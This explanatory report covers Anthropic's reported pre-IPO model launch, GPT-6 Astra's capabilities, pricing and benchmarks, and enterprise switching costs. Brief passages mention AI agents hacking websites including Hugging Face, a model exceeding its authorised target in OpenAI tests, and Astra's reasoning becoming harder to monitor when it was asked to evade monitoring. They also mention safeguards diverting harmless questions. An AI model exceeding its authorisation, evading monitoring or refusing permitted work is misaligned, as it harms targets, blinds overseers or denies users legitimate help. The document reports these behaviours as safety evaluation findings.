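# GPT-6 Astra and the model launch Anthropic considered before its 2026 stock listing

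## The September 2026 report and the two companies

On 18 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, was considering releasing a new model. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the aim was to counter the momentum of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which had launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Six days before the report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for the whole industry to slow down.

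*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026) gives few details about the model itself. One person told the reporters that the company's deliberations included an evaluation of how safe its next model was. People familiar with the company's thinking said it had also discussed how much to spend on new models and how much effort to put into becoming more profitable, at a time when rising interest rates had made investors more attentive to when profits would arrive. Anthropic declined to comment.

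Wang and colleagues do not name the model, give a release date, or say which of Anthropic's lines it belonged to. Fable is the expensive top public line, Opus is a separate line, and Mythos goes first to vetted organisations. The report describes Anthropic as "considering" the launch, so the company had not decided, or at least the sources did not know its decision.

A large AI company is nearly always considering a new model. *曝 Claude 跳过 5.2，直奔 Opus 5.5，周二发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra. Another release in the autumn would not have been surprising. Reuters added a motive, which is hard to check from outside. It did not say whether its three sources worked at Anthropic, at one of its banks or for an investor. A banker on the offering might explain a product plan by the share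 price, while an engineer might describe the same plan as the next scheduled release, and both could be telling the truth.

We can infer little about a launch from the remark about safety, because Anthropic tests its major models before release anyway. An evaluation in progress is compatible with a launch in days, in months or not at all. We can infer even less from the refusal to comment, because US securities law restricts what a company may say in public ahead of an offering. Anthropic had also given Reuters the same answer two weeks earlier, when the question was only about the date of the IPO.

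### Whether anyone else confirmed it

Other outlets carried the story over the weekend and into Monday, but the report about the model seems to come only from Reuters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) is the Reuters text. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic considers launching new AI model in run-up to stock market listing*, credits Reuters in the first line, as does a Chinese version, 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026). Hsiao (2026) hedges with "reportedly" in the title *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*.

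The wording became a little firmer as others repeated the story. Reuters described a "potential launch", while the Chinese text describes a planned one. Kitson wrote of "the urgency to roll out a new model", and nothing in the Reuters text corresponds to that phrase. Anyone who read several versions that weekend could easily have concluded that Anthropic had already decided to launch the model.

The Wall Street Journal published its own report on 18 September about the timing of the IPO. 新浪网's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), an item on the Chinese portal Sina, credits the Journal with the news that Anthropic had moved the offering from October to November. The item's headline also mentions the new model, but the passage it attributes to the Journal is about the date. Two newsrooms therefore reported the delay, but there is no clear sign that a second one reported the possible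 model launch.

In the days before Tuesday 22 September, an account called Lyra posted on the social network X that Anthropic was testing something called Opus 5.5 and meant to release it that Tuesday, as 华尔街见闻 recounted at the time. The rumour was right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, four days after the Reuters report. Anthropic therefore had a new model close to release when Reuters published, which makes the report more plausible. This does not show that Opus 5.5 was the model the three sources had in mind, or that Astra affected its timing.

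### How the two companies earn money

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the use of AI models to individuals and businesses, mainly through subscriptions and metered use. Subscribers pay a regular fee to use the model up to a limit; Anthropic's plans for individuals include Pro and Max. Under metered use, a business connects its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pays for each token, a unit of text that is roughly part of a word. Tokens the customer sends cost less than tokens the model writes.

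At the time of the Reuters report, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5. If a company had the model read 200,000 tokens of contracts and write 20,000 tokens of analysis, the reading would cost $1.00 and the writing $0.50, for a total of $1.50. Running that job ten thousand times a day would cost $15,000 a day.

Metered income thus depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens a job takes and the number of jobs. A cheaper, more efficient model can win customers and still reduce what each of them pays. Opus 5.5 came out at $4 and $20, a cut of 20%. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that typical work would cost about 40% less, because the model also needs fewer tokens. If that held for the contracts, the $1.50 job would fall to $0.90, and Anthropic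 would have to sell two thirds more such jobs to take in the same money.

Investors comparing the two companies had to rely mostly on run rates. An annualised revenue run rate scales revenue from a recent short period, often a month, up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $65 billion by the end of July, the month in which OpenAI's passed $40 billion, according to Wang and colleagues. If Anthropic's run rates are based on a single month, it was taking in about $5.4 billion a month by the end of July, up from $0.75 billion seven months earlier.

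The $65 billion was a run rate, not money Anthropic had already earned. If its monthly revenue had risen in a straight line between those two points, the company would have brought in about $22 billion over the seven months, and less if most of the growth came late. Run rate also has no fixed accounting definition, so the gap between $65 billion and $40 billion is approximate. Investors had to wait for Anthropic's prospectus to see audited figures.

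### What an IPO involves

In an IPO, a company sells shares to the public, and investors then trade them on an exchange. An American company first files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the company's finances and the risks to its business. The company may file confidentially at first, so that the regulator can comment on drafts before rivals and investors read them. It must then publish the document at least 15 days before the roadshow, when the company and its banks present the offering to investors and collect orders. They set the price at the end of this process.

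By early September Anthropic was partway through this process. *Anthropic IPO launch shifts toward mid-October, sources say* (Wang, 2026) names Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi among the banks working on the offering. Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw on and repay as needed. Analysts expected to meet the company after that. A few weeks usually pass between such meetings and the public prospectus, but one of Wang's sources expected a shorter gap because the analysts already knew Anthropic well. Some investors thought the listing could value the company at $2 trillion.

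### From the May funding round to 18 September

The main dates before the report are these:

- May 2026: Anthropic raises money from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion.
- June: Anthropic files for its IPO in confidence. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, goes public at a record $1.77 trillion.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which it promotes for office work, programming and the operation of computers.
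- 4 September: Reuters reports that Anthropic will begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay. On the same day *Fortune* publishes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rules out a listing in 2026.
- 18 September: Reuters reports that Anthropic is considering a new model.

Altman had given the interview on Friday 11 September. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told the magazine, citing "everything happening with safety". He argued that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that swarms of AI agents had hacked websites in the preceding weeks, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It also reports that on Tuesday of that week a researcher had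 publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay to OpenAI's listing that Altman confirmed in September. The *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. Ma notes that a top consideration then was the performance of SpaceX's shares, which jumped after its IPO and then quickly tumbled.

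Whatever the reason, OpenAI's decision to delay its IPO changed Anthropic's position. Investors had expected both companies to list in 2026, and now only Anthropic would. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, thought that this left the next move to Amodei, since he had called for slower AI development on the same day the interview appeared. Wang and colleagues' conclusion was more comfortable for Anthropic. They thought there was less of a race to the public markets because OpenAI would not list that year.

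Meanwhile, Anthropic's IPO schedule was slipping. Until early September, people close to the offering had expected a public prospectus as early as the week of 7 September. On 4 September, Wang reported that they now expected the prospectus in late September, with marketing from mid-October and a listing days before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Two weeks later, two people told Reuters that the IPO could come after the elections, though they did not expect the vote to affect the offering much.

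The first delay is hard to attribute to Astra. Reuters reported it one day after Astra came out, before anyone could have known how well the model would sell, and companies often shift their IPO dates because of paperwork or market conditions. The later move to November is easier to link to the model. According to the Journal's account, as relayed by 新浪网, some of Anthropic's advisers thought the extra weeks would let the company show investors its third-quarter figures now that Astra was on the market. The third quarter ended on 30 September, so those figures would cover four weeks of competition with Astra, which is long enough to show a sudden loss of customers but probably not a slow one.

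## What GPT-6 Astra offered businesses, and what Anthropic sold at the time

In those four weeks Anthropic was competing with a model that OpenAI promoted above all for its ability to operate a computer. Businesses had been connecting AI models to their software for years, usually one program at a time, with developers writing separate code for the customer database, the calendar and the accounts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that this work had been a bottleneck, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). He argued that people already use these programs through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, so a model that can do the same doesn't need a separate connection to each one.

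Earlier models could operate computers too, Anthropic's among them. OpenAI's claim for Astra was that it did so faster and with fewer mistakes.

### One task, step by step

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists updating customer records among the tedious jobs the model can take over. For instance, a customer might email a supplier to say that it has moved offices and has a new person handling invoices. An employee at the supplier could then ask Astra to update the customer's record.

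1. The software that runs Astra takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model with the employee's instruction.
2. Astra replies with an action, say a click on the email program. The software carries out the click and sends back a new picture, and this exchange repeats for the rest of the job.
3. Astra reads the email and notes the new address and name.
4. It switches to the customer database, types the company's name into the search box and finds two branches.
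5. The email does not make clear which branch has moved, so Astra asks the employee.
6. It fills in the fields, saves the record and checks the next picture to see that the change went through.
7. It drafts a reply to the customer and leaves it for the employee to send.

With a purpose-built connection, a program could make the same change in one request to the database, without the risk of clicking the wrong thing. Computer use is therefore most valuable for old or obscure programs that have no such connection, and for jobs too small to justify a developer's time. A business that already had good connections to its main systems had less to gain.

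ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a particular button or field in a screenshot of professional software. Astra got 92.7% right, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, got 76.9%. If each miss were independent, Astra would complete a job of twenty such clicks without a miss 22% of the time, and Sol about 0.5% of the time. In practice, a model can see from the next screenshot that it has missed and try again, so much of the benefit of better accuracy is probably time saved.

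OpenAI also demonstrated Astra filling in a Form 1040 (the US income tax return), formatting a legal document, working in the charting program Power BI and designing a circuit board. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show the range of jobs Astra could attempt, but not how often it succeeded.

### What the launch figures measure

OSWorld 2.0, which gives a model tasks in ordinary desktop programs, is the closest of OpenAI's headline tests to the job above. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for Sol. At those speeds, one copy of Astra would attempt about twelve tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with about six for Sol.

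OpenAI ran only the part of the test that works without internet access, and it counted partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Astra was much faster than OpenAI's earlier model in simulations, but it scored only 2.4 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which got 70.2% in the same table.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI also announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240. Few businesses need research mathematics, so for most these results were at best indirect evidence that the model could handle long, difficult reasoning.

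The most publicised figure was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Franzen, who had received OpenAI's materials before the launch, gives 98.6%, so the number may have changed late. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the adapted one also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

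The standard harness score is fairer for comparing models, because every model is tested with the same harness. But a paying customer would normally use Astra through OpenAI's own software, and might see performance closer to the higher score. Even the higher score would be weak evidence of how well Astra does office work. R&D World reports ARC Prize's own caution that the test's environments are bounded and predictable, while most real tasks are open-ended.

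### Whether businesses could trust it with their systems

A model that controls a mouse and keyboard can do damage, and OpenAI's own models had been behind the attack on Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the episode as embarrassing for the company. OpenAI responded by building a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target to succeed. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

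The 48% rate applies to Sol without its production safeguards, so customers would not have seen it. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a developer can train a model to avoid a known failure without making it careful in general.

OpenAI's computer-use safety test is more relevant to an office, since the company chose tasks to provoke misbehaviour and also ran Claude models on them. Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. This too was an internal OpenAI test, with a simplified setup and without the extra protections its products normally have. On the same launch page, OpenAI acknowledges that when testers asked Astra to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

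### Rollout and price

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organisations, through an access programme called Daybreak. It promised access "over the coming days" to subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, to developers through its API, and to customers of the Microsoft and Amazon clouds. At companies on the Enterprise plan, an administrator had to switch Astra on first.

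OpenAI had reason to go slowly with Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. The launch version reviewed and patched code but refused more advanced security work, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate tasks. In ChatGPT, the user might have to review an action before the work continued, while in the API the task would stop.

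About a week later OpenAI cited customers who used Astra to spot discrepancies in financial statements and to make presentations. On 11 September Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still separated generally available features from those that were restricted, experimental or only announced. When Reuters published its report on 18 September, most businesses had had Astra for two weeks at most, and many of the larger ones had probably not finished testing it.

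Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to news reports and OpenAI's launch page. Customers could pay double the price for up to double the speed. Subscribers could use Astra within their existing allowances and buy credits for more. Popular AI (2026) calculated in *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* that Astra cost exactly 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, and recommended keeping Sol for work it already did reliably. Digital Matters also found that Astra's rates rise when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens.

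### What Anthropic sold in early September

Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra and replaced June's Fable 5 as Anthropic's best generally available model, so it was Astra's direct rival from launch. An investor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called the timing "quite a flex".

Anthropic sold three cheaper lines below Fable, which 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* describes as large (Opus), medium (Sonnet) and small (Haiku). Mythos 5.1 was the same model as Fable 5.1 and had the same price, but its safeguards were designed to permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

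The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Prices for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), and those for the other two models come from OpenAI and Popular AI. Cached input is text the model has already read in the same job.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1.00 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 50 |
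| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 |

OpenAI had set Astra's basic rates at exactly Fable's level. (Anthropic later undercut them, with Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40.)

OpenAI's launch page also compares scores. This selection, in per cent, covers computer use, professional work, coding and academic questions, in that order:

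| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | 72.6 | – | – | 70.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3 | – | 48.7 | 55.5 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 26.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main part | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 |

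Astra's clearest win among these benchmarks was on AutomationBench, where it beat Fable 5.1 by ten points. The coding scores were much closer. Opus 5 came within half a point of Astra on DeepSWE at half the price per token. The two were level on FrontierCode, although OpenAI had given Astra an extra instruction to write clean code. All three Claude models beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, with Fable 5.1 ahead by almost eight points.

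Fable 5.1 has no score in the two computer-use rows, where a buyer would most want a comparison. gmagazine reports that Anthropic measured it at 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 under strict scoring. Astra's 72.6% was scored with partial credit, so comparing the two figures is not very informative.

### The 30-day retention rule

Some businesses could not use Fable at all, regardless of its scores. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it began storing all customers' traffic with the model for 30 days. Many large companies had contracts for zero data retention, under which an AI provider stores nothing they send, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the new rule overrode these contracts.

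Anthropic wanted the data so it could catch misuse. A hacker can split an attack into many harmless-looking requests across several sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument and says the company never trains on business customers' data without permission. It also acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the retention rule difficult. Banks, hospitals and law firms have strict duties about who may hold their clients' information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model.

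Anthropic gave way on 1 September. Under its new scheme, customers would store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, automated systems would scan it, and any warnings would go to the customer's staff. The scheme was due later in the autumn, and until then eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. However, Anthropic's help page *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that Fable 5.1 still requires 30-day retention unless the company has expressly authorised an exception.

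The rule therefore gave Astra less of an opening than one might expect from the summer's complaints. OpenAI likewise offered zero retention on Astra to "eligible" API customers, and was still testing its system for monitoring misuse without keeping the data. Anthropic's Opus 5 had no retention rule, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes. A bank that wanted Claude in August could have used it, though not the strongest version. Anthropic had probably lost some goodwill by then, and a customer that had spent the summer testing OpenAI's models would not necessarily come back just because the terms had improved.

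Fable's safeguards had also annoyed customers by diverting some harmless questions about biology or security to more restricted responses. Axios reports that version 5.1 cut these interventions by 85% for medical and biology questions and by roughly 60% per session for some users' security work. One founder, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

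### The same job on Astra and on Fable

Astra and Fable had the same basic rates, so a simple job cost the same on either. The contract analysis that cost $1.50 on Opus 5 cost $3.00 on both.

In jobs with many steps, by contrast, the model has to reread everything so far at each step. For example, an agent might make 90 requests and write 40,000 tokens while fixing a fault in a large program. If its context grows steadily from nothing to 200,000 tokens, it rereads about 100,000 tokens per request on average, or 9 million over the whole job. Both companies charge $12.50 per million tokens to store new text in the cache, and much less to reread it.

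| Part of the job | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 new tokens, stored in the cache | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 9 million tokens reread from the cache | $9.00 | $2.25 | $9.00 |
| 40,000 tokens written | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $13.50 | $6.75 | $13.50 |

With equal token counts, Astra costs twice as much as Fable 5.1, and the whole difference comes from the cache. The example is plausible. In *Two Meters* (2026), the developer paddo priced ten days of his own programming work with Claude and found that rereading made up 67% of the cost on Fable 5, the same share as in this example.

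However, two models rarely use the same number of tokens. Suppose Astra needed only 45 requests, with half as much new text and half as much writing. The material would grow to 100,000 tokens, and Astra would reread 2.25 million tokens instead of 9 million, because both the number of rereadings and their average length would have halved. Astra's bill would fall to $4.50, a third less than Fable 5.1's, despite Astra's worse price list.

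### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests on AI models, measured these differences in practice. On 9 September it reported that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on both its Coding Agent Index and its Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of tests. It found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index and about 60% as much on the coding index. It attributed the coding saving to Astra using fewer tokens than any other agent in that index.

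The firm's first results had been less favorable to Astra. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, noted on launch day that Astra had scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch page shows nearly the same figures. OODA Loop reported that in coding, Astra had matched the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost but trailed Fable 5.1. A jump of that size within a week more likely reflects a change in how the firm tested or scored the model than an improvement in the model, which is a reason not to rely on a gap of a few points in either direction. The cost advantage is more reliable evidence, since Astra looked cheap for its coding results both times.

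It was less clear that Anthropic's new model saved customers money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical work would cost 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. But *Fable 5.1* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT about early tests, concluded that the new model used so many more tokens that it was no cheaper. Subscribers could fare worse, because the cache discount applied only to customers who paid by the token. According to paddo, users of Anthropic's Max plan complained that Fable 5.1 used up a five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes.

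On this evidence, Astra had caught up with Anthropic's best public model in general ability by mid-September but had not clearly passed it. MindStudio reports that Astra led on one independent measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a record score. Claude still scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam and cost less for rereading text. Vetted organisations could also get Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by Anthropic's measurement, against Astra's 57.9%. For a business choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1, cost per finished task was a stronger reason to switch than general ability, and the business could check that cost on its own work within days.

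## Two views of the threat to Anthropic's lead

Investors disagreed about how many businesses would switch. In September, Wang and colleagues heard from investors on both sides, none of whom Reuters named. Some prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares were reconsidering whether the company was still the leading seller of AI to businesses. Some existing shareholders, and some investors who expected to buy into both companies' IPOs, did not think Astra was a serious threat.

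Both sides had money at stake. Existing shareholders gain if the public pays a high price for their company, and buyers gain if doubts bring the price down. Investors who planned to buy both stocks had less reason to favour either company, so their opinion probably deserves a little more weight.

### Why some investors were worried

The worried investors' argument needs four steps, some of which Wang and colleagues leave unstated:

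1. Businesses buy the model that does their work best for the money, and they move when a better one appears.
2. By mid-September Astra was that model for much of their work. It had tied with Fable 5.1 in independent tests at a lower cost per task, and early figures from the expense platform Ramp and the routing service OpenRouter showed customers spending heavily on it.
3. Anthropic's value rested on its lead in selling AI to businesses. Most of its income came from metered use, so revenue would fall as soon as customers sent their work elsewhere.
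4. A company sets its IPO price on a single day. If Anthropic was behind on that day, investors would pay less for its shares, even if it caught up a month later. It therefore needed a new model before the sale.

Evidence for the first step appeared well before Astra. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset software company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because anyone might take the lead with the next major advance. In August, Kitson wrote in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) that companies regularly changed suppliers after new releases, and that OpenAI was already growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers.

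However, businesses often chose cheaper models over the best one. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest public model over the summer, but it never accounted for more than about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's tools, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The rest went to cheaper Claude models. Miles Clements, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, which has nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier", meaning with the most capable models.

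The 11% probably understates demand for top models, since the White House had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for part of the summer and the 30-day retention rule kept some customers away. Even so, the figure weakens the case for worrying about Astra, which had the same list price as Fable and so competed most directly for a small part of Anthropic's sales. Astra could still take work from Opus if it finished jobs with far fewer tokens, but customers using a cheap Claude model for simple tasks had little reason to consider it.

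### Why others were not

The confident investors started with Anthropic's size. In July, Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, so OpenAI would have had to grow by more than 60% to catch up even if Anthropic had stopped growing.

They also argued that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier, which would protect most of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, draws on the amended S-1 that Anthropic filed in November. It reports that customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year accounted for 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, many of whom could change models in an afternoon.

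Finally, investors expected the lead to keep passing between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others as each released new models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had similarly said in June, when Anthropic was ahead, that its lead "could be fleeting", particularly since Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

The claims that the lead changes every few months and that customers are slow to move fit together only if models overtake each other faster than customers can switch suppliers. If customers followed each change in the lead, being the established supplier would be worth little. Suppose a bank needs six months to approve and install a new supplier, and Astra stays ahead for three. Anthropic may have passed Astra again before the bank finishes, so the bank does better to wait. But a bank that has already approved both companies can move its work within days. The confident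 investors' case therefore depends on how many large customers had already approved both.

### How far ahead Anthropic was

Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100, while a company that counted only what it received would report $80.

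This can explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept a fifth of each payment, its July run rate would fall from $65 billion to $58.5 billion. The cloud companies would have to keep $25 billion a year to bring it down to $40 billion.

By October the gap had not narrowed much. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of that month. Patience recounts that the *Financial Times* found OpenAI's was closer to $50 billion, after earlier reports had put it at $70 billion. On these figures, Anthropic's run rate was about 1.6 times OpenAI's in both July and October. The October numbers are rough, and if OpenAI's was $55 billion, the ratio would be below 1.5.

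Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Growth was 47%, compared with 144% the quarter before. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, and other executives met major investors in October to calm their concerns about the slowdown.

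Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of that quarter, and a rough calculation suggests that much of the slowdown came before its release, probably in August. If the July run rate reflects July's revenue, Anthropic took in about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.5 billion for August and September, or about $5.8 billion a month, only 7% more than in July. The run rate had risen from $47 billion in late May to $65 billion at the end of July. However, a strong August and a weak September would give the same total.

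Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak quarter on Fable's data retention, customers' dislike of recent Opus models, and how impressive Astra was. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. He thinks growth is likely to recover in the fourth quarter, and Sacra's October estimate is consistent with that.

### What makes it easy to switch

A program that uses an AI model sends text to a web address and receives text back. To move from Claude to Astra, a developer changes the address, access key and model name, and adjusts the request format. Routing services such as OpenRouter handle the formatting, so their customers may only have to change the model name.

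A business may also be able to try Astra under a contract it already has, because Amazon and Microsoft sell both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their clouds. Sacra reports that companies often use both suppliers and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task.

Software has also begun to choose which model to use. In October Google launched an agent that picks between its own Gemini models and Claude for each job, based on quality and cost, and Microsoft released a small model that directs requests to other models. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model owns the relationship with the customer. Anthropic could then lose work without any customer deciding to stop using Claude.

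Businesses had reasons to keep a second supplier even when they were happy with the first. Customers who relied on Fable 5 lost it in June when the government intervened. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) reports that in late August, OpenAI set 12 November as the date it would cut off Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Cursor's users were going to lose OpenAI's models inside the tool because of who now owned it.

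Another reason is that a supplier may become a competitor. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra. The move shows that a business built on Claude can leave, but Spellbook's motive was unusually strong and unrelated to Astra's quality.

### What makes it hard

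A large company usually has to review a new AI supplier before employees may give it confidential material. Security staff check where the data goes, who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it, and lawyers check the contract. If the model can operate a computer, which was Astra's main attraction, someone also has to decide what it may access or change on the company's systems.

The company then has to test its own work again, because the long instructions developers write to get reliable results from one model may work less well on another. A small drop in accuracy may not matter in a chatbot, but an insurer that uses a model to assess applications needs to find the new errors before its customers do.

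Tools built around Claude add to the work of switching to another model, to varying degrees. Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, are mostly text that a developer can adapt for another model. Anthropic's rivals can also use the Model Context Protocol, its standard for connecting models to other software. Claude Managed Agents, for which Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for each active session, would be harder to replace because Anthropic runs the whole working environment and keeps track of unfinished jobs. Large deployments also involve many people, and Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

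Anthropic's customers can generally cut their use or leave with little or no notice, the company disclosed in its S-1 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to move businesses to multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, up from $10.8 billion in June. The $13.8 billion equals about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

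Even a committed customer can easily leave once it has used up the tokens it agreed to buy. A business might commit to spending $10 million in a year and use up its tokens in seven months. Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts for further purchases, which has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. The customers who use up their tokens early are also the ones whose use is growing fastest.

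The most striking figure in favour of loyalty is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which Rijo puts at approximately 900%. This measure normally compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, so customers who together spent $1 million then would now spend $9 million. Because it is a total, it can hide the loss of customers. If ten customers had each spent $100,000 and nine of them left, retention would still be 900% as long as the tenth now spent $9 million. The figure also covers a year in which almost everyone was buying more AI, so it is weak evidence of how customers would react to a better offer.

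Anthropic's own rise is some evidence against the idea that large companies change suppliers slowly. OpenAI was the better-known supplier in 2025, but Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch in the middle of that year, according to Futurum Group. By July 2026 Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI.

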